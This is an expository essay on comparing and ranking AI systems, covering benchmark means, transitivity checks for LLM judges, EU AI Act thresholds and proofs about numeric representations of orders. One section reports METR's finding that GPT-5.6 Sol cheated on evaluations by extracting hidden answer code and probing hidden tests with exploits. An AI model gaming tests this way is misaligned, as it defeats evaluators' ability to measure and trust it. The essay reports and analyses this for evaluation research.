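Results on one kind of task do not always carry over to another. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports a new round of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's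 staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did better at coding than at these tasks, so an order established on software with automatic checks is weak evidence about work that needs judgement. If the design task is scored by the number of useful designs, every model scores zero, so the task doesn't rank any model above another.

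### How to count cheating

A scoring rule defines what counts as success on a single attempt, and the choice of rule can change the order of systems. The clearest published case is METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, but the result depends on how one treats the attempts in which Sol cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

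| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The interval is very wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

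The rule also affects how Sol compares with other systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it under the standard rule but far above it if cheating counts as success. Even under the standard rule, the order of Sol and Mythos Preview is uncertain because Sol's interval extends to 40 hours.

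The same thing can happen with a plain average. Suppose A made 100 attempts at coding tasks, and 20 of its 90 successes exploited a bug. If these 20 count as successes, A's mean is 63.3 and A ranks first. If the evaluator discards them, A has 70 successes in 80 attempts, or 87.5%, and still ranks first with a mean of 62.5. If they count as failures, A's coding score drops to 70 and its mean to 56.7, which puts A below B and level with C. The relation changes even though the systems are the same.

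The right rule depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to buy working software should count a stolen answer as a failure, while someone who worries that a system will break out of a test environment is interested in the exploit itself. METR's standard rule is flawed for both purposes because it gives the same zero to a system that cheated but could have solved the task honestly and to one that could not have solved it at all. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which show up when the demands of a task vary, from propensities, which show up when the incentives vary. A horizon that counts cheating as failure mixes the two. METR believes that the wording of the prompt can influence how often a model cheats, so changing a sentence in the instructions might lengthen or shorten the measured horizon.

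METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It was sensible to use several procedures when one had failed, though some of the evidence came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this review did not lead it to change any conclusion.

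### Capability as a disposition

All six relations start from how systems performed. Voudouris and colleagues object that performance is only a sign of a capability, which they treat as a disposition. They characterise a capability by how the chance of success varies with the demands of the task, and write this as a function p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour of interest (say, a correct answer), π stands for the properties of the task and its context, and θ for the properties of the system. Measuring a capability then takes more than averaging scores over a benchmark. An evaluator proposes which properties of a task make it demanding, measures those properties without looking at how AI systems perform, and then varies them.

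They illustrate the objection with a cup of tea. People who have no theory of heat dip eight indicators into it, including a piece of chocolate, a hand and some tubes of unknown liquids. Five of the eight respond, so the people declare that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea tends to give a higher figure, but a different set of indicators would give a different figure for the same tea, and the figure provides no basis for judging temperatures outside the indicators' range.

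Much of this criticism is correct when applied to relation (1), which compares means. A solves 60% of the mathematics tasks, with its success rate falling from 100% at level 1 to 10% at level 5. A system that solved 60% at every level would have the same mean but would be six times as likely to solve a task at level 5. Judging performance on harder tasks requires the curve of success rate against difficulty.

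In the tea example, the number of indicators that respond is a poor measure of temperature, but it can still be a sound basis for saying which of two cups is hotter. Suppose each indicator responds at every temperature above some fixed point. Then a hotter cup sets off every indicator that a cooler cup sets off, and perhaps more, so its count can't be lower. Two different collections of indicators will therefore never rank two cups in opposite ways, though one may show a tie where the other shows a difference.

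This works because all the indicators respond to one quantity. Systems A, B and C do not follow that pattern, since A does better than B on code and worse on long documents. A different mix of tasks can therefore reverse the order of A and B, which could not happen with the cups. Whether a mean score ranks systems by a single underlying capability is partly an empirical question, because it depends on whether systems that do better in one category also tend to do better in the others.

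Relation (5) comes much closer to what Voudouris and colleagues ask for. In their example, an evaluator tests arithmetic by varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The evaluator then reports a response curve, or a number derived from it, such as the most steps at which the system still succeeds with high probability. Comparing systems by that number gives relation (5), with steps as the measure of difficulty. METR's time horizon also meets one of their main criteria, because human working time does not depend on which tasks AI systems fail.

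How long a task takes a person may not determine how hard it is for an AI system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for inference and serving. These are a company's estimates about its own agents, and the kinds of work may also differ in length. Still, they suggest that length is only one of several demands that matter.

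If there are several demands, relation (5) needs a threshold for each. One system might manage more steps of arithmetic and another handle longer numbers. As before, the evaluator must then either accept that some pairs of systems are incomparable or find a rule that combines the thresholds.

### A defence of benchmarks

A defender of benchmarks can make the weaker claim that the mean score ranks systems on T, and that this ranking can be useful even if the score measures no disposition. Voudouris and colleagues accept part of this, allowing that such scores help with comparisons and narrow engineering purposes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, is sceptical about most other uses of benchmark scores but accepts that they rank systems in roughly the right order. If real capability generally rises with the score, a higher score is evidence, though not proof, that a model is better at the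 underlying skill.

Jo and Wilson discuss a practical version of the reply, in which a benchmark is a tool for fast engineering work. An average is easy to compute and communicate, and some vagueness about what it measures is tolerable if the average correlates with performance in use. Jo and Wilson do not call this use illegitimate, but they answer that its users still make assumptions about which variation matters and which is noise, and that writing these assumptions down need not slow the work.

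The modest reply seems right for the claims it covers. "A has a higher mean than B on T" needs no theory of dispositions, and an engineering team can find out whether systems with higher scores also serve its customers better. But developers and regulators often want forecasts about tasks that are harder than those in T or of a different kind, and the reply does not support such forecasts.

### Five theories of capability

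Jo and Wilson mainly argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. They describe five such theories, all developed for testing people.

Classical test theory takes an observed score to be a true score plus random error, and capability is the average. This is the theory behind relation (1), and Jo and Wilson find it behind nearly all AI evaluations. Item response theory instead assumes a hidden ability θ. In its simplest useful form, the probability of answering question i correctly is

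σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here bᵢ is larger for harder questions, and aᵢ describes how strongly success on the question depends on ability. If aᵢ and bᵢ are known, the estimate of θ rises with the sum of aᵢ over the questions the system got right. Suppose three questions have aᵢ equal to 2, 1 and 0.5. A system that answers only the first correctly has a sum of 2, and a system that answers only the other two correctly has a sum of 1.5. The first system therefore has a higher estimated ability, even though its accuracy is half that of the second. If all the aᵢ are equal, ranking systems by estimated θ or by accuracy gives the same order.

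Voudouris and colleagues object to the usual way of applying this theory to AI, in which evaluators infer task difficulty from the systems' own failures. Adding a stronger system to the data can shift the estimates for all the others, even though their capabilities have not changed. A system's unweighted mean score on a fixed set of tasks does not depend on which other systems are tested.

Two further theories replace the single ability with a list of skills. Answering 3 + 4 − 1, for instance, requires both addition and subtraction. Cognitive diagnostic models estimate which skills a test-taker has mastered, allowing for slips and lucky guesses. Bayesian network models also represent dependencies between skills. Both produce a profile of skills, so it is natural to compare two systems using relation (2), with skills in place of categories. The fifth theory takes account of response time.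 For AI systems, Jo and Wilson suggest replacing seconds with a measure such as the number of reasoning tokens, because the delay before an answer depends heavily on the hardware.

They applied the first four theories to the answers of seven open models on eight tasks, with each question in several wordings. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but item response theory could give different ability estimates for equal scores. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. One of them, the network model, included world knowledge as an extra skill and attributed to it many of the failures on film recommendations and causal judgements. It therefore rated the models' social reasoning markedly higher than the other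 theory did.

The study used seven models and eight tasks, too few to show how often the choice of theory matters. It does suggest that an order may be less likely to change with the theory than an explanation of why one model did worse. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating an analysis under other plausible theories where feasible and reporting where the results differ.

### A comparison written into law

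The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a relation of this kind. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk. Its provider has extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

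The Act specifies part of a procedure. It gives the direction of the comparison ("match or exceed") and the class of models to compare with. Article 51 calls for evidence from appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks. Annex XIII lists criteria that the European Commission must consider when the Commission itself designates a model, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, access to tools and number of users. But the Act does not name a task set, a scoring rule or a harness, and it has no rule for combining conflicting results.

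These omissions matter if no model is best at everything. Suppose a new system E scores 60 for code, 50 for mathematics and 80 for long documents on the invented task set. Ranked by mean score, A is the most advanced of the original four, with 63.3. E has the same mean, so it qualifies. Under relation (2), A, B and C are all "most advanced", since no system is above any of them. E matches or exceeds B but not A or C, and the definition leaves unclear whether matching one of the three is enough. If it required matching the best score in each category (90, 80 and 80), even A would fail.

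In place of the missing procedure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A model can fall on either side of this threshold, and two auditors with the same records should get the same answer. However, the test measures the resources used in training, and a developer with better methods may get more capability from less computation. To account for this, the Act has the Commission amend the threshold when necessary, for example after algorithms or hardware improve.

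## Checking that every pair is comparable and that there are no cycles

A faithful φ requires a complete and transitive relation. If the relation's definition does not guarantee both properties, the evaluator must check the results pair by pair for completeness, then triple by triple for transitivity.

### Marking the pairs

A set of n systems contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four systems give 6 pairs and twenty give 190. The evaluator marks each pair as *ordered*, *equal*, *incomparable* or *untested*. A pair x, y is incomparable only if the results establish that neither x ⪰ y nor y ⪰ x holds. If the results do not determine which of the first three labels applies, the pair is untested.

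Only incomparable pairs, not untested ones, count against completeness. Take relation (2), "at least as good in every category", and suppose that nobody has run the mathematics tasks. A leads B in code by 90 to 60 but trails in long documents by 40 to 80, so A and B are incomparable whatever their mathematics scores. A leads D in both categories, which rules out D ⪰ A, but A ⪰ D still depends on mathematics, so this pair is untested. Once the mathematics scores are included, A ranks above D, but A, B and C are incomparable with one another, so the relation is not complete.

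Ranking A above C without testing that pair, because A is above B and B is above C, assumes transitivity, which is the next thing to test. Some leaderboards infer untested pairs on a large scale. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. If the list has 20 models including the baseline, this tests 19 pairs and leaves 171 untested. No three models have all three of their pairs tested, so the results could not reveal a cycle.

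Marking two systems "equal" because their scores are close can also break transitivity. Suppose an evaluator marks systems equal when their scores are within 3 points, and three systems score 50, 52 and 54. The system with 52 is equal to both of the others, but the one with 54 is above the one with 50.

### Going through the triples

Four systems form 4 triples and twenty form 1,140. When every pair is comparable, a triple violates transitivity if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z but z ≻ x. Each of the three comparisons can be a win, a tie or a loss, so there are 27 patterns, of which 13 are weak orders. Of the other 14, 2 are strict cycles (x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x, or the same with every result reversed) and 12 contain one or two ties, as with the scores of 50, 52 and 54.

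If every pair has a result, an evaluator who checks every triple doesn't need to search separately for longer cycles. Suppose w ≻ x, x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ w. If w ≻ y, then w, y and z form a cycle of three. Otherwise y ⪰ w, and the triple w, x, y violates transitivity. Repeating this step reduces a cycle of any length to a triple that violates transitivity. But if the pairs w–y and x–z are untested, an evaluator who checks only triples can miss the cycle of four.

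Relation (3), "ahead in more categories", is complete by definition, but one of the four triples of invented systems fails.

| Triple | Results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B, B over C, C over A, each by 2 categories to 1 | Strict cycle |
| A, B, D | A over B; both over D | Transitive |
| A, C, D | C over A; both over D | Transitive |
| B, C, D | B over C; both over D | Transitive |

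A single strict cycle rules out a faithful φ, as it did in rock, paper, scissors. The three results would require φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A), so φ(A) would have to be larger than itself. This proof uses only the requirement that a strictly better system gets a larger number. If incomparable pairs alone are the problem, a function can still meet that one-way requirement while giving numbers to the incomparable systems.

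To judge whether a rate of cycles is high, we need to know the rate expected by chance. If three pairwise results are independent coin flips, 2 of the 8 equally likely outcomes are cycles, so the baseline is 1 in 4, or on average 285 of the 1,140 triples among twenty systems. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses the same baseline to test whether female fish order three males consistently more often than the 6 times in 8 expected by chance. This baseline applies only to strict cycles. If wins, ties and losses were equally likely, 14 of the 27 possible patterns, or 52%, would violate transitivity in the wider sense that includes ties.

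### How often language models produce cycles as judges

Most of the published evidence concerns relation (4), preference by judges, where the judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers that 20 models gave to the AlpacaEval instructions. They asked the judge about each pair of answers twice in each of the two possible orders, and averaged the probability it gave to each answer. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie.

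They then picked four triples of models, some far apart in quality and some close, and calculated the share of instructions on which the judge's three verdicts violated transitivity. They also repeated the calculation without the tie band.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large gaps | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
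| Large gap, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small gap, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Two small gaps | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The columns with ties give the paper's main result, about 4–8% for the stronger judge and 21–23% for the weaker one. Most of these cases are not cycles. Without the tie band, the rate is at most 3% for both judges, compared with 25% by chance, and GPT-3.5-Turbo no longer looks clearly worse than the other judge.

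That does not make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts depended on which answer came first. Averaging over both orders left its preferences close to 0.5, and Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, then decided the verdicts in a consistent way. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so numbers that represent transitive verdicts might measure length instead of capability.

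To compare whole models, Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and found no strict cycle among the 20 models. A less careful protocol, with one call per comparison and the answers in random order, produced a cycle, though such cycles were still rare. In it, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

The rankings also depended on which model was the baseline. Using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline gave 20 rankings, and only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. Between any two rankings, 61% of models kept their place on average. This can happen without a cycle, because a baseline ranking depends on how often each model beats one particular opponent. Model X might beat baseline P more often than Y does but beat baseline Q less often, even though direct comparisons put the four in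 the order X, Y, P, Q. Comparing all 190 pairs raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after correcting for answer length. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that matches each model with only a few opponents of similar strength. It gave nearly the same ranking, but it leaves most pairs untested, so it can't replace the check for cycles.

### Why another study reports 68%

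*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses AlpacaEval instructions and reports non-transitivity of 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is a percentage of answers, whereas the rates above are percentages of instructions for one triple of models.

For each question, they compared every pair among seven answers and drew an arrow from the loser to the winner. If the verdict changed with the order of presentation, they drew arrows both ways, as for a tie. They then looked for groups of three or more answers in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other. They counted every answer in such a group as non-transitive, unless all the answers in the group tied.

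Just a few irregular results can put all seven answers in one group. This happens if a judge ranks the answers in a clear order but can't tell neighbours apart, or if it ranks them perfectly except that the last answer beats the first.

| Judge's verdicts on seven answers | Strict cycles | All failing triples | Share by Yu and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear order, but neighbours tie | 0 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 100% |
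| Clear order, but the last beats the first | 5 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 100% |

So the 68% doesn't separate cycles from chains of ties, and the rate of strict cycles could be low. The data also differ. Yu and colleagues had the judge explain its reasoning before each verdict. When Xu and colleagues tested this on three closely matched models, they found that it raised the number of instructions with violations by GPT-4-Turbo from 68 to 153.

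Yu and colleagues then trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Removing the verdicts that caused non-transitivity before training reduced the measure from 64.28% to 50.50% on average, but agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) shows a similar contrast within a single data set. Four judges compared summaries of 30 documents by eight systems, and only strict cycles were counted. When judging coherence, the judges produced cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share of documents reached 67%. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate per triple can produce a cycle in many documents. Coin flips would produce at least one cycle on practically every document. In the worst case, one judge produced cycles in 30.4% of the triples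 on a single document, slightly above the chance rate.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), commenting on a study of human choices, criticise the use of an index of intransitivity that no model of choice supports. This matters in studies of AI judges, where readers cannot interpret a reported percentage without knowing whether it counts triples, answers or documents, and whether it includes ties.

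These judges are also old. Gupta and Kumar's paper dates from April 2026, but it uses GPT-4o-mini and three open models of a similar generation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examines the agreement, consistency and bias of 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the cycle rates above comes from a judge that recent, so we can't safely assume that stronger judges have stopped producing cycles.

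### Three sources of cycles

Sampling error is the simplest source of cycles. If three systems are equally good and judges compare each pair on a limited number of requests, each result is close to a coin flip, and the three results form a cycle about a quarter of the time. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 55% of 100 requests. The standard error of each rate is about 5 points, so the results are only weak evidence of a real cycle. With the same rates on 10,000 requests, the standard error is half a point, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

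An evaluator can measure this uncertainty by simulation. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odours, draws 10,000 sets of three preference values from the range that measurement error allows and classifies each set as transitive or not. With AI systems, an evaluator can resample the tasks and record how often the cycle reappears. Collecting more verdicts on the same few tasks would not show how much the cycle depends on which tasks were chosen.

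An inconsistent judge can produce a cycle that more data will not remove. For example, if a judge always picks the answer it sees first, and the evaluator always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on any number of requests. Showing each pair in both orders turns all three results into ties. An evaluator can therefore detect this kind of cycle by repeating the comparison with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the order, the wording of the prompt or the labels, and checking whether the verdict changes.

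In Xu and colleagues' test on three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, violated transitivity on 68 instructions. On 67 of them, at least one verdict depended on the order of the answers. Order affected none of the verdicts on 217 instructions, and only one of these showed a violation. Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but other causes explain very few of the violations for these three models. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria helped only slightly.

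A judge's earlier verdicts can also distort its later ones. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) had open-weight models choose between gambles from sets of five. Across 30 combinations of gambles and formats, the majority preferences of 12 models had no cycles in an average of 22.7 combinations. When the prompt included the model's ten previous choices, the average fell to 11.1. Although the task was not judging, the result is a good reason to start a fresh conversation for each comparison.

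Cycles can also come from mixing orders that are each consistent. In the invented data, the systems rank A, B, C on code; C, A, B on mathematics; and B, C, A on long documents. The majority verdicts form a cycle even though there is no noise and no erratic judge. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785, and Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty to other ways of combining rankings. Yu and colleagues give an example with answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness. An evaluator can detect such a mixture by splitting the results by category, judge or type of request. If each part is transitive and the cycle appears only in the total, the aggregation caused it.

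The parts are harder to find when they are inside one model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items on each of four topics: jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and whom a runaway car should hit. The models were expressing their own preferences and beliefs, not ranking AI systems. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

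Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistencies in the data than one noisy ordering could produce, even with the prompt and the order of the items held fixed. They then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings. In most cases, it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The orderings can be quite different. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, ranked third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41% and 41st in the dominant one.

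This is decent evidence that a mixture is a useful description, but it does not establish that the orderings exist inside the model. The paper acknowledges that correlated errors could look the same and that nobody has validated the orderings independently. A mixture also can't explain every result. The statistical model found a single ordering for Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, yet they too were more inconsistent than one noisy ordering allows. The test for inconsistency is stricter than a search for cycles, because it requires x to beat z at least as often as x beats y and as often as y beats z. If x beats y 70% of the time, y beats z 70% of the time and x beats z 60% of the time, the choices fail the test even though they contain no cycle.

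### Testing for a mixture of orders

A simple inequality shows whether a mixture of consistent orders could have produced three win rates. Write P(A over B) for the probability that A wins a comparison with B. If every comparison follows some strict ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", since agreeing with all three would make it a cycle. It must also agree with at least one. The sum is the average number of statements the rankings agree with, so it must lie between 1 and 2. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* gives the condition in this two-sided form. With up to five alternatives, if the condition holds for every triple, some mixture of rankings fits all the win rates exactly. With six or more, the condition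 is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(C over A) | Sum | Majority cycle? | Could a mixture produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No, all tied | Yes |

The top row shows the invented data set, with a category drawn at random for each comparison. Its sum equals the limit, and results like these can never exceed it because each category ranks the systems by their scores. The test is more informative for judges, who see two answers at a time and never state a full ranking. A sum of 2.4 would suggest that a judge is inconsistent or that the mixture changes from one pair to another, for example because different people judged different pairs.

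Song and colleagues note that a model can pass this test and still have a majority cycle, or fail it and have none. Passing is also weak evidence of coherence, as the bottom row shows. When Song and colleagues raised the temperature, which pushes choice probabilities towards 50%, their 20 models passed the mixture test more often. The researchers attribute the increase to the arithmetic, not to better preferences.

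Observed win rates can exceed the limit by chance. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a patient study with 15 choices per pair, therefore applied a statistical test to any choices that broke the inequality. A comparison of AI systems needs the same kind of test before anyone attributes a violation to the judge.

### What to do after a failure

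If the cycle comes from sampling error or from the judge, the evaluator can use more tasks, present the answers in both orders, start fresh conversations or add judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several language models as judges and estimates how reliable each one is. These steps don't remove a cycle that comes from real differences between kinds of task. In that case, the evaluator can narrow the task set, change the relation or give up the single number.

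Narrowing the task set to code alone gives the order A, B, C, D, and any other single category also gives a weak order. Narrowing it to two categories may not. On code and mathematics, A leads B in both, but C ties with each of them by winning one category and losing the other. This removes the strict cycle, but C is tied with two systems that are not tied with each other, so there is still no faithful φ. The evaluator has to repeat the whole check after every change, and the claim must name the narrower task set.

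Changing the relation to "higher mean" also gives the order A, B, C, D, but it requires assuming that a point in code is worth as much as a point in mathematics, which relation (3) did not require. The evaluator should be able to defend that assumption without mentioning which model ranks first.

Reversing the fewest results needed to break the cycle is not a good substitute. In the invented data, reversing any one of the three results breaks the cycle, and the choice determines whether A, B or C comes first. Gupta and Kumar tried this kind of repair on real judgements of coherence. Compared with counting wins, it brought the ranking closer to the human one for one of the four judges, made no difference for two, and moved it further away for the fourth, GPT-4o-mini.

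If the buyer's mix of work is unknown and all three categories matter, there may be no good reason to rank A, B and C against each other. The evaluator can publish the three category scores and add that A, B and C all score higher than D in every category.

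## Constructing the numbers and checking that they are faithful

If a relation on a finite set S of systems is complete and transitive, an evaluator can find a faithful φ by counting. For each system x, φ(x) is the number of systems in S, including x, that x is at least as capable as. If "at least as capable" means "has at least as high a mean", A gets 4 because its mean of 63.3 is the highest in the invented data set. B gets 3, C gets 2, and D, which has the lowest mean, gets 1.

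Counting also works when systems tie. If A's exploits count as failures, its mean drops to 56.7, the same as C's. B then gets 4, A and C get 3 each, and D gets 1. No system gets 2, but φ is still faithful because it only has to reproduce the order and the ties.

### A proof for finite sets

A relation ⪰ on a finite set S has a faithful φ if and only if ⪰ is a weak order.

If a faithful φ exists, then ⪰ is complete and transitive because ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers. For any x and y, φ(x) ≥ φ(y) or φ(y) ≥ φ(x), so x ⪰ y or y ⪰ x. If x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, then φ(x) ≥ φ(y) ≥ φ(z), so x ⪰ z.

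For the other direction, suppose ⪰ is a weak order. Let L(x) be the set of systems that x is at least as capable as, and let φ(x) be the number of systems in L(x). We have to show that φ(x) ≥ φ(y) if x ⪰ y, and that φ(x) < φ(y) otherwise.

If x ⪰ y, then L(x) contains every z in L(y), because x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z imply x ⪰ z by transitivity. Therefore φ(x) ≥ φ(y).

If x ⪰ y fails, then y ⪰ x by completeness, and the same argument shows that L(y) contains every member of L(x). L(y) also contains y, which L(x) does not. So L(y) has at least one more member than L(x), and φ(x) < φ(y). This last step needs S to be finite, because an infinite set can gain a member without getting larger.

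The theorem also provides a quick test of whether a relation is a weak order. Under relation (3), "ahead in more categories", A is at least as capable as A, B and D; B is at least as capable as B, C and D; C is at least as capable as A, C and D; and D is at least as capable as only itself. The counts are therefore 3, 3, 3 and 1. A and B have the same count although A ≻ B, so the counts are not faithful. The counts for a weak order are always faithful, so relation (3) is not a weak order. With twenty systems, an evaluator can compute twenty counts and compare them with the 190 pairwise results, rather than check 1,140 triples. Finding which systems form the cycle still requires checking triples.

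Suppes and Zinnes prove the theorem slightly differently, by numbering the classes of tied objects instead of the objects themselves. They also stress that other sets of numbers may be as good as the one constructed. For example, the mean scores 63.3, 60.0, 56.7 and 33.3 represent the order as faithfully as 4, 3, 2 and 1 do.

### Adding systems one at a time

A drawback of counts is that a system's number can change when another system joins S. Rizza sketches a method that avoids this by numbering items as they arrive. An item above all the earlier ones gets a number higher than any so far, an item below them all gets half the lowest number, and an item between two neighbours gets the average of their numbers. Suppose C, A, D and B arrive in that order and C gets 1. Then A gets 1.5, D gets 0.5 and B gets 1.25, and no earlier number changes.

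The same idea proves the theorem for countable sets, a result that goes back to Cantor. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, lists the members of the set, keeps the numbers assigned to the first n, and chooses a number for the next that preserves the order. Suppes and Zinnes give a more detailed proof. When a new member falls between two earlier ones, they assign it the first rational number in a fixed list that lies between the numbers of those two. A suitable number always exists because there is a rational number between any two rational numbers.

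Plain counting fails on some countable sets. Suppose that a model improves with every extra token of budget, and that S contains a version of it for each budget of 1, 2, 3, ... tokens. The version with n tokens gets the count n. If S also contains two systems that beat every version of this model, one better than the other, both are at least as capable as infinitely many systems, so counting can't separate them.

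Weights that shrink quickly enough solve the problem. List the systems as x₁, x₂, x₃, … in any order and define

φ(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with x ≻ xₙ.

The sum is never more than 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. To show that φ is faithful, suppose first that x ⪰ y. If y ≻ xₙ, then x ⪰ xₙ by transitivity. We can't also have xₙ ⪰ x, because together with x ⪰ y it would give xₙ ⪰ y, which contradicts y ≻ xₙ. So x ≻ xₙ. Every term in the sum for y is therefore also in the sum for x, and φ(x) ≥ φ(y).

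Now suppose that x ⪰ y fails. Then y ≻ x by completeness, so the sum for y contains every term in the sum for x. The system x has some position k on the list. The sum for y contains 2⁻ᵏ because y ≻ x, while the sum for x does not, because no system is strictly more capable than itself. Hence φ(y) ≥ φ(x) + 2⁻ᵏ > φ(x).

The formula also works for finite sets. All the columns below represent the order by mean score faithfully.

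| System | Mean | Count | Weighted sum, list A, B, C, D | Weighted sum, list D, C, B, A | Arrival order C, A, D, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.3 | 4 | 7/16 | 7/8 | 1.5 |
| B | 60.0 | 3 | 3/16 | 3/4 | 1.25 |
| C | 56.7 | 2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1 |
| D | 33.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An evaluator who had to number an endless sequence of systems would use the method of arrivals, which needs only finitely many comparisons for each new system. The weighted sum requires comparing each system with the whole list, including systems that nobody has built yet, but it gives a single formula and a short proof.

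### Where a weak order is not enough

A buyer might compare two systems by accuracy and look at speed only if the accuracies are equal. If we write each system as a pair (a, s) of accuracy and speed, then (a, s) ≻ (b, t) when a > b, or when a = b and s > t. Mathematicians call this order *lexicographic* because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing the next letter only when the earlier letters agree. The order is complete and transitive, but if accuracy and speed can be any real numbers and S contains every combination, no faithful φ exists.

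Suppes and Zinnes call this the classical example and leave the proof as an exercise. Dean gives a short proof. Suppose that a faithful φ exists. For every accuracy a, the system with speed 2 is above the system with speed 1, so φ(a, 2) > φ(a, 1). Let q(a) be a rational number between these two values. If b is a higher accuracy than a, then even the slower system at b is above the faster system at a, so φ(b, 1) > φ(a, 2). The interval for b therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, so q(b) differs from q(a). Each real number would then have its own rational number, which is impossible because the real numbers, unlike the rational numbers, cannot be arranged in a list.

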